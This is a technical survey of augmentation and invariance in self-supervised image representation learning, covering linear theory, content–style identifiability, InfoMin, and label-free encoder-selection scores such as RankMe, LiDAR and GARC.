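Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, found an exact solution for linear networks. Their model minimises the average squared distance between the outputs for two views. To prevent collapse, each output number must have a mean square of 1 across all views, and different output numbers must be uncorrelated. When augmentation simply adds random noise, the solution keeps the directions with the highest ratio

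data variance / (data variance + augmentation variance)

For other augmentations, the ratios are the eigenvalues of S^(−1/2) G S^(−1/2). Here S is the average of t(x)t(x)ᵀ over photographs x and alterations t, and G is the same average after replacing each view t(x) with the mean view of its photograph.

Suppose each photograph consists of two independent numbers, the length of the petals and the brightness of the light. Petal length is the signal, with a variance of 1, and brightness is a nuisance, with a variance of 9. The embedding has room for only one number.

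| Augmentation variance, petal length | Augmentation variance, light | Ratio, petal length | Ratio, light | What the embedding keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | Light |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.91 | Tie |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.75 | Petal length |
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Light |

In the first row, augmentation disturbs both numbers equally, yet the model keeps the nuisance because of the condition on the output's size. To output the petal length, the network must divide it by √1.1, and two views of a flower then differ by 0.18 in mean square. To output the light, it must divide by √9.1, and the views differ by only 0.02, because the disturbance is small compared with how much the light varies between photographs.

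Once the augmentation variance along the light exceeds 0.9, the model keeps the petal length. But the last row shows that strongly augmenting the nuisance is not enough if the augmentations disturb the signal even more. For the model to keep the signal, the ratio of augmentation variance to data variance must be larger along every nuisance direction than along any signal direction.

The ratio in the table is also the correlation between the two views along that direction. Canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s, finds the directions in which two sets of measurements correlate most. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes self-supervised learning as a closely related method that creates its two sets of measurements by augmentation.

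### Why more photographs do not help

In the paper's general model, random noise corrupts each photograph once, before augmentation, so both views contain the same noise. The augmentation can add fresh noise of the same kind, scaled by α, to each view. In the flower example, the light already has an augmentation variance of 0.1 and needs a little over 0.8 more. This requires α² > 0.8/9, or α above about 0.3, so the fresh noise can be much weaker than the real variation in light.

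Van Assel and colleagues proved that a linear model trained with labels learns to ignore the noise as the number of photographs grows, whichever augmentation is used. In a small sample, bright light may happen to coincide with one species, so the model gives the light some weight. With more photographs, that species appears under many kinds of light, and the weight shrinks to zero.

A self-supervised model has no labels to show that the light is irrelevant. More photographs only give a more precise estimate of the light's variance, which remains 9. The model keeps the nuisance even with unlimited data if α is below the threshold, but recovers the signal from a sample of any size if α is large enough.

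These proofs assume that signal and nuisance occupy separate directions and that the nuisance is unrelated to the label. Real photographs often violate both assumptions. Fog, for example, adds a grey tint and also hides parts of the object.

### Reconstruction favours large variation

Reconstruction methods, such as the masked autoencoder (MAE), train a network to restore an altered or partly hidden input. For the linear version, Van Assel and colleagues found that the model keeps the directions with the highest value of

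data variance / √(data variance + augmentation variance)

With an augmentation variance of 0.1 in both directions, this gives 0.95 for the petal length and 2.98 for the light. The model keeps the light because restoring a photograph requires getting its largest variations right. It would prefer the petal length only if the augmentation variance along the light were above 80. For the joint-embedding model, that threshold is 0.9.

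Reconstruction has the advantage when the nuisance is weak. If the light had a variance of 0.5 and augmentation did not change it, reconstruction would score it at 0.71 and correctly keep the petal length. The light would be identical in both views, so its joint-embedding ratio would be 1 and the joint-embedding model would keep the light. With a single signal direction, the advantage shifts to joint embedding once the nuisance's variance exceeds the signal's.

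The researchers therefore recommend reconstruction when irrelevant variation is small and little is known about which augmentations would work. They recommend joint embedding when irrelevant variation is large or good augmentations are available.

### Tests on corrupted photographs

To test this on deep networks, Van Assel and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs and trained two joint-embedding methods, BYOL and DINO, and the reconstruction method MAE on them. Each photograph kept the same corruption throughout training, so both views contained it. The table gives linear-probe accuracy at the mildest and most severe of five corruption levels.

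| Method | Pixelation | Random noise | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 66.7% → 58.7% | 67.2% → 56.4% | 70.1% → 63.8% |
| DINO | 68.7% → 60.2% | 67.6% → 59.0% | 69.4% → 64.9% |
| MAE | 64.9% → 46.8% | 61.6% → 44.8% | 64.1% → 51.3% |

MAE lost 16 percentage points on average and DINO lost 7, although both used the same architecture. This agrees with the theory but tests it only indirectly, because pixelation and blur mainly remove information, whereas the theory is about added variation.

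In a more direct test, researchers corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs in 16 ways at five strengths, then added a weak version of the same corruption to the augmentations. When the corruption was fairly heavy fog, this raised SimCLR's accuracy from 49.0% to 67.1%. With the heaviest fog, it raised VICReg's from 43.5% to 70.9%. The added fog did not have to match the strength of the fog in the data, as the theory would predict.

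The overall count is less convincing. Added corruption helped SimCLR in 67.5% of the 80 combinations, but the researchers tried two levels of corruption for each. If a combination counted as improved when either level beat no corruption, chance alone would give about 67%. VICReg improved in 85% of cases, though with only four kinds of corruption.

In the same experiments, corruptions such as fog and frost could cut SimCLR's accuracy in half, from about 80% to 40%, while the accuracy of a supervised network trained with the same augmentations stayed fairly stable.

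Adding matched noise requires knowing what the noise is like. In microscope images, the noise's strength usually depends on each pixel's brightness, in a way that varies between instruments. In *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation*, Patil and Wang (2026) learn a rescaling of brightness that makes the noise about equally strong everywhere. A ready-made denoising network then estimates the clean image, and the program adds fresh noise for each view and undoes the rescaling. On images of human immune cells, this improved classification of the cells' stage of division by up to 28.6 percentage points over standard self-supervised training.

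Rescaling without fresh noise did no better than standard training, so the gain depended on the fresh noise. Without rescaling, the fresh noise did not match the real noise, and it made BYOL collapse and MoCo-v2 perform worse. This is good evidence that the augmentation has to resemble the nuisance variation.

### Content and style

Von Kügelgen and colleagues, who built the Causal3DIdent images, take a different approach that doesn't require a linear network. They assume that a function f produces each photograph from two groups of hidden variables, x = f(c, s). The content c is whatever augmentation never changes, and the style s is whatever it may change. A view is then f(c, s̃), with the same content and partly new style. Their theorem needs three further assumptions:

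- f is smooth, and the hidden variables can be recovered smoothly from the photograph.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and practically every combination of their values can occur.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and the variables that change together can take any nearby combination of values.

The theorem concerns an encoder g that has as many outputs as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, and that minimises

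E ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x̃ is the altered photograph and H is the entropy, which is highest when the outputs fill the available space evenly. SimCLR's loss approximates this one when there are many negatives. The theorem states that g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h, so the embedding contains all the information about the content and depends on nothing else.

The proof first shows that some function of the content alone gives identical outputs for both views and spreads them perfectly evenly. This function achieves the lowest possible loss, so every optimal encoder must do both. Such an encoder cannot depend on style, because some change of style would then alter its output and the two views would no longer match. It also cannot merge different contents, because its outputs would then not fill the space evenly.

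Here even a tiny change of style is enough, unlike in the flower example, because the augmentation leaves the content unchanged. In the linear model, an undisturbed signal has a ratio of 1, and any augmentation of the nuisance brings its ratio below 1. The flower example has a threshold of 0.9 only because its augmentation also disturbs the petal length. The size of the embedding also matters. In simulations, embeddings with too few dimensions lost some content, and those with too many also encoded style.

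An embedding that depends only on content can still be used to predict style if style depends on content. If tulips are usually red, for example, an embedding that records only the species still gives a good guess at the colour. In simulations with five content and five style variables, a regression on the embedding recovered the content almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.98). For style, R² was 0.07 when all the variables were independent but 0.80 when style depended on content.

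"Content" here means whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, even if it isn't meaningful. A camera's colour cast counts as content if no augmentation changes it, and petal colour counts as style if the augmentations include recolouring. Von Kügelgen and colleagues stress that the choice of augmentations implicitly determines what counts as content, and they urge particular care in fields such as medical imaging.

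Real training also falls short of the theorem. An object's class is content under every augmentation tried on Causal3DIdent, so the encoder should always have recovered it, yet training with small crops alone lost it. The paper suggests that this may be because altering finished images changes several hidden variables together and adds variation that the rendering program could never produce, or because training on a finite sample may not reach the best solution. *Position* (2025), which calls for theory that is closer to practice, likewise argues that the usual models of augmentation are too simple to describe heavy crops. A heavy crop can remove the flower altogether, which changes the content.

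Even when the theorem holds, h may mix the content variables, so no single number in the embedding need correspond to petal length. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) shows that augmentations can be designed to separate them. These augmentations make the content variables fluctuate around a fixed average, with recorded strengths that differ from image to image. Under further assumptions, the differences in strength identify the individual variables, though not their order, scale or starting points.

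### Sharing only what the task needs

Neither the linear result nor the content theorem determines which properties an embedding should keep. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, start from the downstream task. They measure what two views v₁ and v₂ have in common by their mutual information I(v₁; v₂), which is the amount that one view reveals about the other. Their InfoMin principle is that the best views for predicting a label y minimise

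I(v₁; v₂) subject to I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y)

Each view must contain as much information about the label as the whole photograph does, and the views should share as little else as possible. Suppose a photograph shows one of eight equally common species in front of one of sixteen equally common backgrounds, chosen independently. Identifying the species takes 3 bits of information, and identifying the background takes 4. Views that share both have 7 bits in common, 4 of which don't help identify the species, while views that share only the species have the ideal 3. If augmentation is so strong that the views share only 2 bits, no embedding based on the shared information will always be enough to identify the species.

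As augmentation gets stronger, accuracy should therefore rise and then fall. Tian and colleagues found this pattern when they made views from two patches of one photograph and moved the patches apart. They tried offsets from 64 to 384 pixels, and accuracy on STL-10 and CIFAR-10 was highest at 128. Varying the strength of colour changes and crops on ImageNet also gave a peak in accuracy. These experiments estimate I(v₁; v₂) from the contrastive loss, and the estimate is only rough because it depends on the network.

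The best views depend on the task, because y appears in the condition. To identify the background in the example, the ideal views would share the 4 bits of background and differ in species. The content theorem also implies this dependence, since a task can rely on the embedding only for information that the augmentations leave fixed. No choice of augmentations is ideal for both tasks, although an embedding that keeps all 7 bits would serve both reasonably well.

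Tian and colleagues also trained a network to produce views by transforming an image's colours and splitting the result into two parts. Training it only to minimise the information shared between the views gave 82.4% accuracy on STL-10, hardly better than the 81.5% from splitting the original red, green and blue channels, and results varied widely between runs. Adding some labels, so that the network could preserve the information the task needed, raised accuracy to 86.0%.

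Their clearest demonstration uses artificial videos in which a handwritten digit moves across a photograph. One view was several frames, and the other was a later image that shared only chosen properties with those frames. They then fitted linear models to the frozen embeddings for three tasks. Random guessing gives an error of about 90% on the first two.

| What the views share | Error, naming the digit | Error, naming the background | Error, locating the digit |
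|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |

Each task worked well only when the views shared the property it needed, but sharing that property was not enough. When the views shared all three properties, the encoder learned about the background and almost nothing about the digit. This contradicts the InfoMin result's assumption that the encoder keeps everything the views share. Augmentations may therefore have to remove a dominant property, even one that is harmless in itself, because it keeps the encoder from learning the others.

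### How one property crowds out another

A later theory explains how this crowding can happen. In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) extend the correlation rule to encoders that can compute any function of a view. They prove that the best embedding of r numbers keeps the r uncorrelated functions of one view that are easiest to predict from the other. These functions are closely related to the leading eigenvectors of the augmentation graph.

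In the flower example, a linear model that outputs two numbers would keep both the light and the petal length. But if both quantities follow bell curves, a nonlinear encoder would fill its first eight numbers with functions of the light and record the petal length only in the ninth. The light has a correlation of 0.989 between views, and suitable polynomials of the light have correlations of 0.989², 0.989³ and so on. Even 0.989⁸, which is about 0.915, is higher than the petal length's correlation of 0.909.

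Luthra and colleagues measure how well a yes-or-no task survives by a number B. If a single view determines the answer, B is the share of the answer's variance that a linear model can explain from the embedding. It is 1 when the task survives fully and 0 when it is lost. For an embedding rescaled so that its r numbers are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, they bound the error of a simple classifier that has m labelled examples per class:

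error ≤ 1 − B + (r − B)/m + (1 − B)/(1 − B + 2mB)

With ten numbers and a hundred examples per class, B = 0.9 guarantees an error below 20%. At B = 0.5 the bound is about 60%, which is worse than guessing, so it guarantees nothing. B depends on the task as well as the encoder, so one encoder can have a high B for one task and a low B for another. For example, an encoder trained on recoloured faces might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose their hair colour.

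### When every change counts as irrelevant

Fleissner, Ghoshdastidar and Kpotufe (2026), in *An Analysis of Self-Supervised Pre-Training with Dependent Samples*, give the most direct version of the idea that augmentations should cover the nuisance variation. They take features g(x) from some layer of a network and compute the change each augmentation t causes, u = g(t(x)) − g(x). They treat the directions of these changes as irrelevant and keep the k directions in which the features change least, measured by the average of uuᵀ.

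This method assumes that the features have already been rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, so its rule is the same as in the linear result. Dividing the petal length and the light by their standard deviations leaves augmentation variances of 0.1 and 0.011, so this method would also keep the light. In a test on handwritten digits with noise added near the edges of the image, a few of the directions that changed least were enough to reach the best accuracy.

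The analysis supports using many augmentations of each image. Views of one image are not independent, but the paper proves that its error bound for finding the right directions is never worse with many views per image than with one. For some augmentations, such as random masking, using many views makes the bound much better.

However, the rule relies on the strong assumption that if a small change leaves the right answer the same, a larger change in the same direction will too. This is true of a linear predictor if the small change leaves its answer exactly the same, but it can fail for real tasks. For example, a strawberry still looks ripe if its colour shifts slightly from red towards green, but a larger shift makes it look unripe. Demirel and colleagues likewise argue that an embedding may need to keep some of the variation that augmentation introduces, though they also show that too much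 of this variation makes prediction from a single view harder.

Augmentations that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. Fleissner and colleagues give the example of masking pixels. Hiding any one pixel leaves a photograph's subject recognisable, but if the set of augmentations includes a mask for every pixel, every direction counts as irrelevant and the features a task needs may disappear.

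## Can invariance scores find the better embedding without labels?

Researchers usually choose between trained encoders by fitting linear probes, which requires labelled data. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers have tuned all existing joint-embedding methods this way, so using one in a new field still requires labels from that field. A score computed from the embeddings alone would remove that need. Several such scores can pick good settings within one training method, often within about a percentage point of the choice labels would give. None has been shown to rank encoders from different methods reliably, and the successful ones measure more than invariance.

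Invariance alone is a poor score. Suppose models A and B each produce one number per view. In model A, the variance among views of one photograph is 0.01, and the variance among the photographs' averages is 0.02. In model B, these variances are 0.1 and 1.

Model A is more invariant, but model B separates different photographs better. In model A, the mean squared difference between embeddings is 0.02 for two views of the same photograph and 0.06 for views of different photographs, only three times as large. In model B, the differences are 0.2 and 2.2, a factor of eleven.

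Dividing the within-image variance by the between-image variance would rank model B higher. But an encoder that recorded only whether a photograph was taken indoors could have a very low ratio and still be useless for naming flowers. A good score also has to reflect how many different things the embedding records.

### RankMe: counting the directions in use

RankMe is the best-known version of the effective rank. Garrido and colleagues put the embeddings of N photographs into a matrix with one row per photograph and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the embeddings extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

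RankMe = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ

apart from a tiny constant added to each pₖ. Four equal singular values give a RankMe of 4. Two singular values of 3 and 1 give 1.75, because the embeddings use the second direction less than the first.

The argument for the score is that a linear probe cannot create new directions. If the embeddings vary along only five directions, the probe's outputs can vary along at most five, which is too few to fit a hundred classes well. Garrido and colleagues prove that the highest possible training accuracy rises with the rank and levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes. The proof covers only training accuracy on the embeddings being scored, which are usually the projected ones. They checked by experiment that the relationship also holds for test accuracy, the encoder's output and other datasets.

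The researchers tested RankMe on 110 models trained with five methods, including SimCLR, VICReg and DINO, varying settings such as the temperature, the loss weights and the learning rate. For each setting, they compared the model with the highest RankMe score to the one with the best labelled accuracy on ImageNet. The average gap in ImageNet accuracy was under half a percentage point. For probes on the projected embeddings, the largest gap was 1.3 points. α-ReQ, an earlier score based on how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next, sometimes failed badly. Choosing VICReg's learning rate with α-ReQ gave a model with 36.2% accuracy, compared with 59.7% using RankMe.

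RankMe uses one embedding per photograph and no augmented views, so it doesn't measure invariance. It probably works for comparing runs of the same method because the training loss already makes every run align its positive pairs, so the runs differ mainly in how far their embeddings have collapsed.

An embedding can have a high rank and still be poor, since random outputs also fill every direction. Garrido and colleagues found that the VICReg model with the highest rank was not the best at telling car models apart. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) describes a more serious failure. In 13 training runs, probes could read less information from the encoder late in training, yet the encoder's RankMe rose in all 13. It still rose in 11 of them after the researchers subtracted the average embedding. The decline appeared with every probe they tried, including small nonlinear networks.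 RankMe computed on the projected embeddings stayed near its maximum throughout, so it did not reveal the decline either. The researchers selected these runs because the encoder had declined, so the result shows that RankMe can rise while an encoder gets worse, but not how often this happens.

### LiDAR: comparing images with their own views

Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, added the missing information about views. They treat each photograph as its own class and apply linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for finding the directions that best separate classes. The calculation has five steps:

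1. Make several views x̃ of each photograph x and compute the network's output e(x̃) for each one.
2. Average the outputs for each photograph to get μₓ, and compute the covariance of these averages across photographs. This is the between-image covariance, Σ_b.
3. Compute the covariance of the views around their own photograph's average, then average it over photographs. Adding a small constant δ to each diagonal entry gives the within-image covariance, Σ_w.
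4. Form the ratio matrix Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2).
5. Compute the effective rank of this matrix with the same formula as RankMe, using its eigenvalues in place of the singular values.

Each eigenvalue is the ratio of between-image to within-image variance along one direction. It is 2 for model A and 10 for model B. If the ratio is λ, the correlation between views is λ/(1 + λ), which gives 0.67 for model A and 0.91 for model B. This correlation determines what a linear joint-embedding model keeps.

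Suppose an embedding has three uncorrelated numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across photographs. Augmentation adds a variance of 0.1 to the first two numbers and 10 to the third. RankMe, computed on the unaltered photographs, is 3. The ratios of the variance across photographs to the variance from augmentation are 10, 10 and 0.1, so LiDAR is 2.06. The third number adds little to LiDAR because its value depends much more on the augmentation than on the photograph.

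Thilak and colleagues also prove that appending pure noise to an embedding cannot noticeably raise LiDAR if δ is small. The noise has the same average for every photograph, so its between-image variance is zero. But the noise could raise RankMe, because it adds new directions.

LiDAR still does not measure the amount of invariance. If augmentation added ten times as much variance to all three numbers, the ratios would fall to 1, 1 and 0.01. LiDAR would remain 2.06, because the effective rank depends only on each ratio's share of the total. Only the constant δ could cause a slight change. For the same reason, models A and B both have a LiDAR of 1, the only possible value for an embedding of one number.

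Greater invariance can even lower LiDAR. An embedding with two ratios of 10 has a LiDAR of 2. If training makes the encoder much more invariant along one direction, raising that direction's ratio to 1,000, LiDAR falls to 1.06. LiDAR therefore measures how evenly the embedding's ability to tell images apart is spread over its directions.

### How well LiDAR predicts probe accuracy

Thilak and colleagues tested LiDAR most thoroughly on I-JEPA, a method that hides parts of an image and predicts their embeddings from the visible parts. They used 1,000 images, with 50 differently masked copies of each as the views. They compared the scores with probe accuracy on ImageNet using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.82 means that the two measures order about 91% of pairs the same way.

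They also computed RankMe on augmented images, to separate the benefit of LiDAR's formula from the benefit of including the augmentations. They varied one training setting at a time in the grid search and drew 20 combinations of settings in the random search. The table gives Kendall's tau, computed from the trained copy of the network for methods that also have a slow-moving copy.

| Models compared | RankMe | RankMe on augmented images | LiDAR |
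|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, grid search | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, random search | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec (also trained by masking) | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

In I-JEPA's grid search, about 70% of LiDAR's advantage over RankMe disappeared once RankMe also used augmented images. In the random search, RankMe on augmented images had the highest correlation. The choice of formula mattered much more for the other three methods, especially VICReg, whose loss directly encourages a high rank.

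A score that orders most pairs of models correctly can still miss the best model. For each score, the next table gives the probe accuracy of the I-JEPA model with the highest value.

| How the model was chosen | Grid search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 70.6% | 69.0% |
| RankMe | 56.8% | 53.4% |
| RankMe on augmented images, trained copy | 67.9% | 53.4% |
| LiDAR, trained copy | 67.9% | 61.2% |
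| LiDAR, slow-moving copy | 65.1% | 66.9% |

RankMe on augmented images had a tau of 0.90 in the random search, yet the model selected for having the highest score was almost 16 percentage points worse than the best. The selected model was an outlier, and one outlier hardly affects a correlation over many checkpoints.

The table also shows that someone without labels would not know which copy of the model to compute LiDAR on. Using the trained copy led to the better model in the grid search, but using the slow-moving copy did in the random search. With VICReg, the same problem arises in choosing a layer. LiDAR predicted accuracy well when the researchers computed it on the encoder's output, but on high-dimensional projected embeddings they sometimes found a negative correlation.

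LiDAR also requires knowing the training augmentations, which an encoder's publisher may not have released. *IdEst* (2026) instead estimates the embeddings' intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe them even if they lie on a curved surface. It found that LiDAR performed strongly when the augmentations were available, but that its own score selected comparably good models without them when choosing across all the settings at once. It also found that RankMe performs poorly on I-JEPA.

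### A score based on overlap

Zhang and colleagues derived a score, the average confusion ratio (ACR), from their theory that training groups images of a class through shared views. They count a view as confused if the nearest view of any other photograph is at least as close to it as the farthest view of the same photograph. ACR is the share of views that are confused.

Neither a low nor a high ACR guarantees quality. Weak augmentations confuse few views, and on CIFAR-10, ACR before training kept rising even when the crops became too severe for good accuracy. The researchers therefore compared confusion before and after training:

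ARC = (1 − ACR after training) / (1 − ACR before training)

If moderate augmentation confuses 90% of views before training and 70% after it, ARC is 0.3/0.1 = 3. With weak augmentation, confusion might fall from 10% to zero, for an ARC of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. With very strong augmentation, it might fall only from 98% to 97%, for an ARC of 0.03/0.02 = 1.5. ARC is high when the augmentations make photographs hard to tell apart and training makes them much easier to tell apart.

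One extreme view can distort ARC. For example, a heavily altered view of a car may be closer to a view of a horse than to the other views of the car. The researchers' generalised score, GARC, can replace the farthest and nearest distances with means or medians, and the nearest photograph with the kth nearest. Of the six versions they tried, those using means or medians worked best across the full range of accuracies.

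Among CIFAR-10 models trained with different augmentations, GARC had a correlation of 0.954 with probe accuracy. The correlation was 0.905 for an existing score, the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts how far an image has been rotated. This rotation score is higher for embeddings that keep information about rotation, so here sensitivity to rotation predicted quality. Garrido and colleagues note that the score can work only if rotation is not one of the training augmentations.

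GARC does slightly better than the rotation score, but its more important advantage is that it takes less computation, because it needs no extra classifier. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of GARC on models whose accuracies they already knew, so a test with the version chosen in advance would be stronger evidence. GARC also needs the network's state before training, which is easy to save in one's own experiments but rarely available for a published encoder.

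### The training loss as a score

The simplest score without labels would be the training loss, which already combines the closeness of positive pairs with some measure of spread. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it was nearly useless for finding the better embedding, since the InfoNCE loss mostly stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 while probe accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. As in SimCLR's augmentation tests, a model with a harder matching task could have a better embedding.

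Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, report much better results for a loss with two parts:

loss = λ × SIGReg + (1 − λ) × prediction loss

The prediction loss is the average squared distance between each view's output and the mean output for the large crops of the same photograph, so it measures invariance. The SIGReg term prevents collapse. It projects the outputs onto many random directions and measures how far their distribution along each one is from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

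The training loss ranked models in almost the same order as probe accuracy did, with a Spearman correlation (a correlation between two rankings) of about 0.85 in absolute value. This held across several datasets and architectures, for models that differed in learning rate, weight decay, training length and λ. These settings don't change the views, which may be why the loss was informative here but not in the tests of InfoNCE, where the augmentations varied.

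Accuracy depended on both parts of the loss. When Balestriero and LeCun plotted one part against the other, models of similar accuracy lay along downward-sloping straight lines. A model with a higher prediction loss could therefore be just as accurate if its outputs were closer to the target distribution.

Changing λ also changes the scale of the loss, so the raw values are not fully comparable. Dividing the loss by λ^0.4 raised the correlation to nearly 0.99. This means that when λ is ten times larger, the loss is divided by an extra factor of about 2.5. The researchers found the exponent by comparing the loss with labelled accuracy, so finding it required labels. But roughly the same exponent worked for several datasets and models, so someone using LeJEPA on new data could try it without labels.

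### When more variation between views helps

Scores that divide between-image variance by within-image variance penalize every difference between views. Demirel and colleagues argue that an embedding may need some of this variation. To support their argument, they define augmentation thickness as the within-image variance along a direction divided by the between-image variance, the inverse of the ratio in LiDAR. Augmentation thickness is 0.5 for model A and 0.1 for model B.

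Their theorem has two parts. Suppose y is a property of the photograph, scaled to have a variance of 1, and d² is the error of the best linear prediction of y from the average embedding of each photograph. For a single direction with thickness θ, the error of the best linear prediction from one view is

d² + a²θ/(1 + θ)

where a is the weight that the prediction from the averages gives to that direction, after rescaling it to have a between-image variance of 1. If the averages predict y perfectly, then d = 0 and a = 1. The error from one view is 0.33 for model A and 0.09 for model B. Given equally well-organised averages, then, more variation between views makes prediction harder.

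The second part limits how well organised the averages can be:

d ≥ √E − √θ

Here E is the smallest error that any method could achieve when predicting y from one view, and θ is the largest thickness in any direction. Suppose the task is to say whether a photograph contains a bee, and E is 0.25 because many crops miss the bee. If θ is 0.01, then d is at least 0.4, and predictions from the averages have an error of at least 0.16. If θ is 0.25 or more, the theorem gives no such lower bound.

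If an encoder gives almost the same output for every view of a photograph, its output for a crop with the bee is almost the same as its output for a crop without it. The output for the crop without the bee can't reveal the bee, so the other output can't either. The averages can record the bee only if the encoder responds differently to the crops that show it.

This second part applies to averages over many views, but a probe normally receives one embedding of the whole photograph. The same limit applies to the probe if that embedding is close to the average, as it will be in a highly invariant encoder.

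The experiments support the idea that a better embedding need not be more invariant. Demirel and colleagues added a penalty on the encoder's output, called SACReg, to the original losses of six methods, including SimCLR, BYOL, DINO and VICReg. The penalty averages the encoder's outputs over each photograph's views and becomes large if these averages hardly vary along some direction. The researchers trained every version three times on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet.

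With SACReg, the effective rank of the encoder's output rose for all six methods. Classification accuracy also improved for all six, both when using the labelled photographs with the closest embeddings and when using a linear probe, though the linear-probe gain for VICReg was small. The cosine similarity of positive pairs generally fell. The part of the prediction error caused by variation between views grew on average, but the photographs' average embeddings became better organised by class. Choosing an encoder only by the closeness of positive pairs would therefore generally have meant choosing the worse one.

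Lower invariance does not by itself explain the gains, because SACReg also changed how the averages were spread. Making the encoder less invariant helped only when its effective rank also rose substantially. Adding LeJEPA's own SIGReg term to its encoder output lowered the similarity of positive pairs from 0.96 to 0.73, but the effective rank rose only from 7% to 9% of its maximum, and linear-probe accuracy fell from 60.4% to 58.9%.

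The rule that set the strength of the SACReg penalty for the other methods made DINO worse, so the researchers tried three smaller values and kept the one with the best labelled accuracy. This weakens the claim that SACReg works for any method.

### Invariance of a classifier's predictions

Some of the strongest published correlations between invariance and quality come from classifiers trained with labels. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2022) introduced effective invariance, a score that requires no labels for the test photographs. If a classifier gives the same class to a photograph and its altered copy, with confidences p and p′, the score is √(p p′). If the classes differ, the score is 0. For example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 in the same class give a score of 0.79.

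They tested 150 ImageNet classifiers, rotating the images by quarter and half turns in one set of tests and converting them to grey in another. On the standard ImageNet validation set and three test sets containing unusual images such as sketches, the correlation between rotation invariance and accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.93. A common alternative measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities for the original and altered images, predicted accuracy well on the standard set but had correlations no stronger than 0.3 on the others. This divergence is low when both predictions are uncertain, even if they favour different classes.

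Invariance also predicted which datasets a given classifier would do badly on. Deng and colleagues tested classifiers on many corrupted versions of ImageNet, and each classifier was more accurate on the versions where its predictions were more invariant. The correlation was above 0.93 for each of the three classifiers in the main test.

These correlations don't show that invariance makes a classifier accurate. A classifier that labels both the original and the altered photograph correctly gives them the same class, so higher accuracy tends to raise the score by itself. The score also includes confidence, which can rise with accuracy for other reasons. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that networks built to be invariant to rotation might not follow the trend, because their design makes them invariant whether or not they classify well.

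A classifier's invariance is also a poor guide to the invariance of its embedding. As *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* showed by adding unused numbers to an embedding, the embedding's invariance can change while every prediction stays the same. With an encoder h, a classifier c and added information q(x), the new encoder and classifier are:

h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)), c′(u, v) = c(u)

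The new classifier ignores q, so c′(h′(x)) = c(h(x)), but the new embedding changes whenever q does. In a test on CIFAR-10, the added numbers raised a probe's accuracy at identifying the alteration from 59% to 79% without changing any predictions. The paper's general theorem states that predictions determine a property of the embedding only if every allowed encoder-classifier pair that makes those predictions has that property.

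The construction is deliberately artificial, but the paper also tests ordinary networks trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs with water or land backgrounds. It uses five training methods, with settings chosen to give them similar accuracy. The table gives averages over ten runs, and its third column shows how far augmentation moves an embedding.

| Training method | Accuracy | Distance under augmentation | Effective rank |
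|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.39 | 35.7 |
| Narrow layer before the output | 88.3% | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| Penalty on the information kept | 88.8% | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Penalty on changes under augmentation | 89.0% | 0.33 | 20.8 |
| Contrastive loss using labels | 88.8% | 0.36 | 18.7 |

The distances vary so much between runs that most of the differences in that column could be due to chance. The differences in effective rank are much clearer, but they had no visible effect on accuracy. This fits Garrido and colleagues' result that accuracy stops benefiting from rank once the rank exceeds the number of classes, since this task has only two classes. An embedding with an effective rank of 1.9 would probably be a poor starting point for classifying two hundred species.

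### One method or several

Most of the successes above come from comparing models trained by the same method. Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only this way, because performance depends on more than rank. VICReg's loss has terms that raise the rank, and SimCLR's does not, so a difference in rank between the two may reflect their losses more than the quality of their embeddings. Thilak and colleagues also compared only models of the same kind.

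Another problem with LiDAR is that its within-image variance depends on how each method makes its views. In I-JEPA, that variance comes from hiding parts of the image, and in SimCLR it comes mainly from cropping and recolouring. Using the same alterations for all encoders would make their scores comparable, but it would penalise an encoder for keeping any property that those alterations change, such as colour.

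Comparing scores across training methods can be misleading. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) tested encoders trained with different self-supervised objectives on disease detection. The encoders' order by effective rank did not match their order by detection performance, and the paper warns against reading a higher rank as a better ability to tell patients apart.

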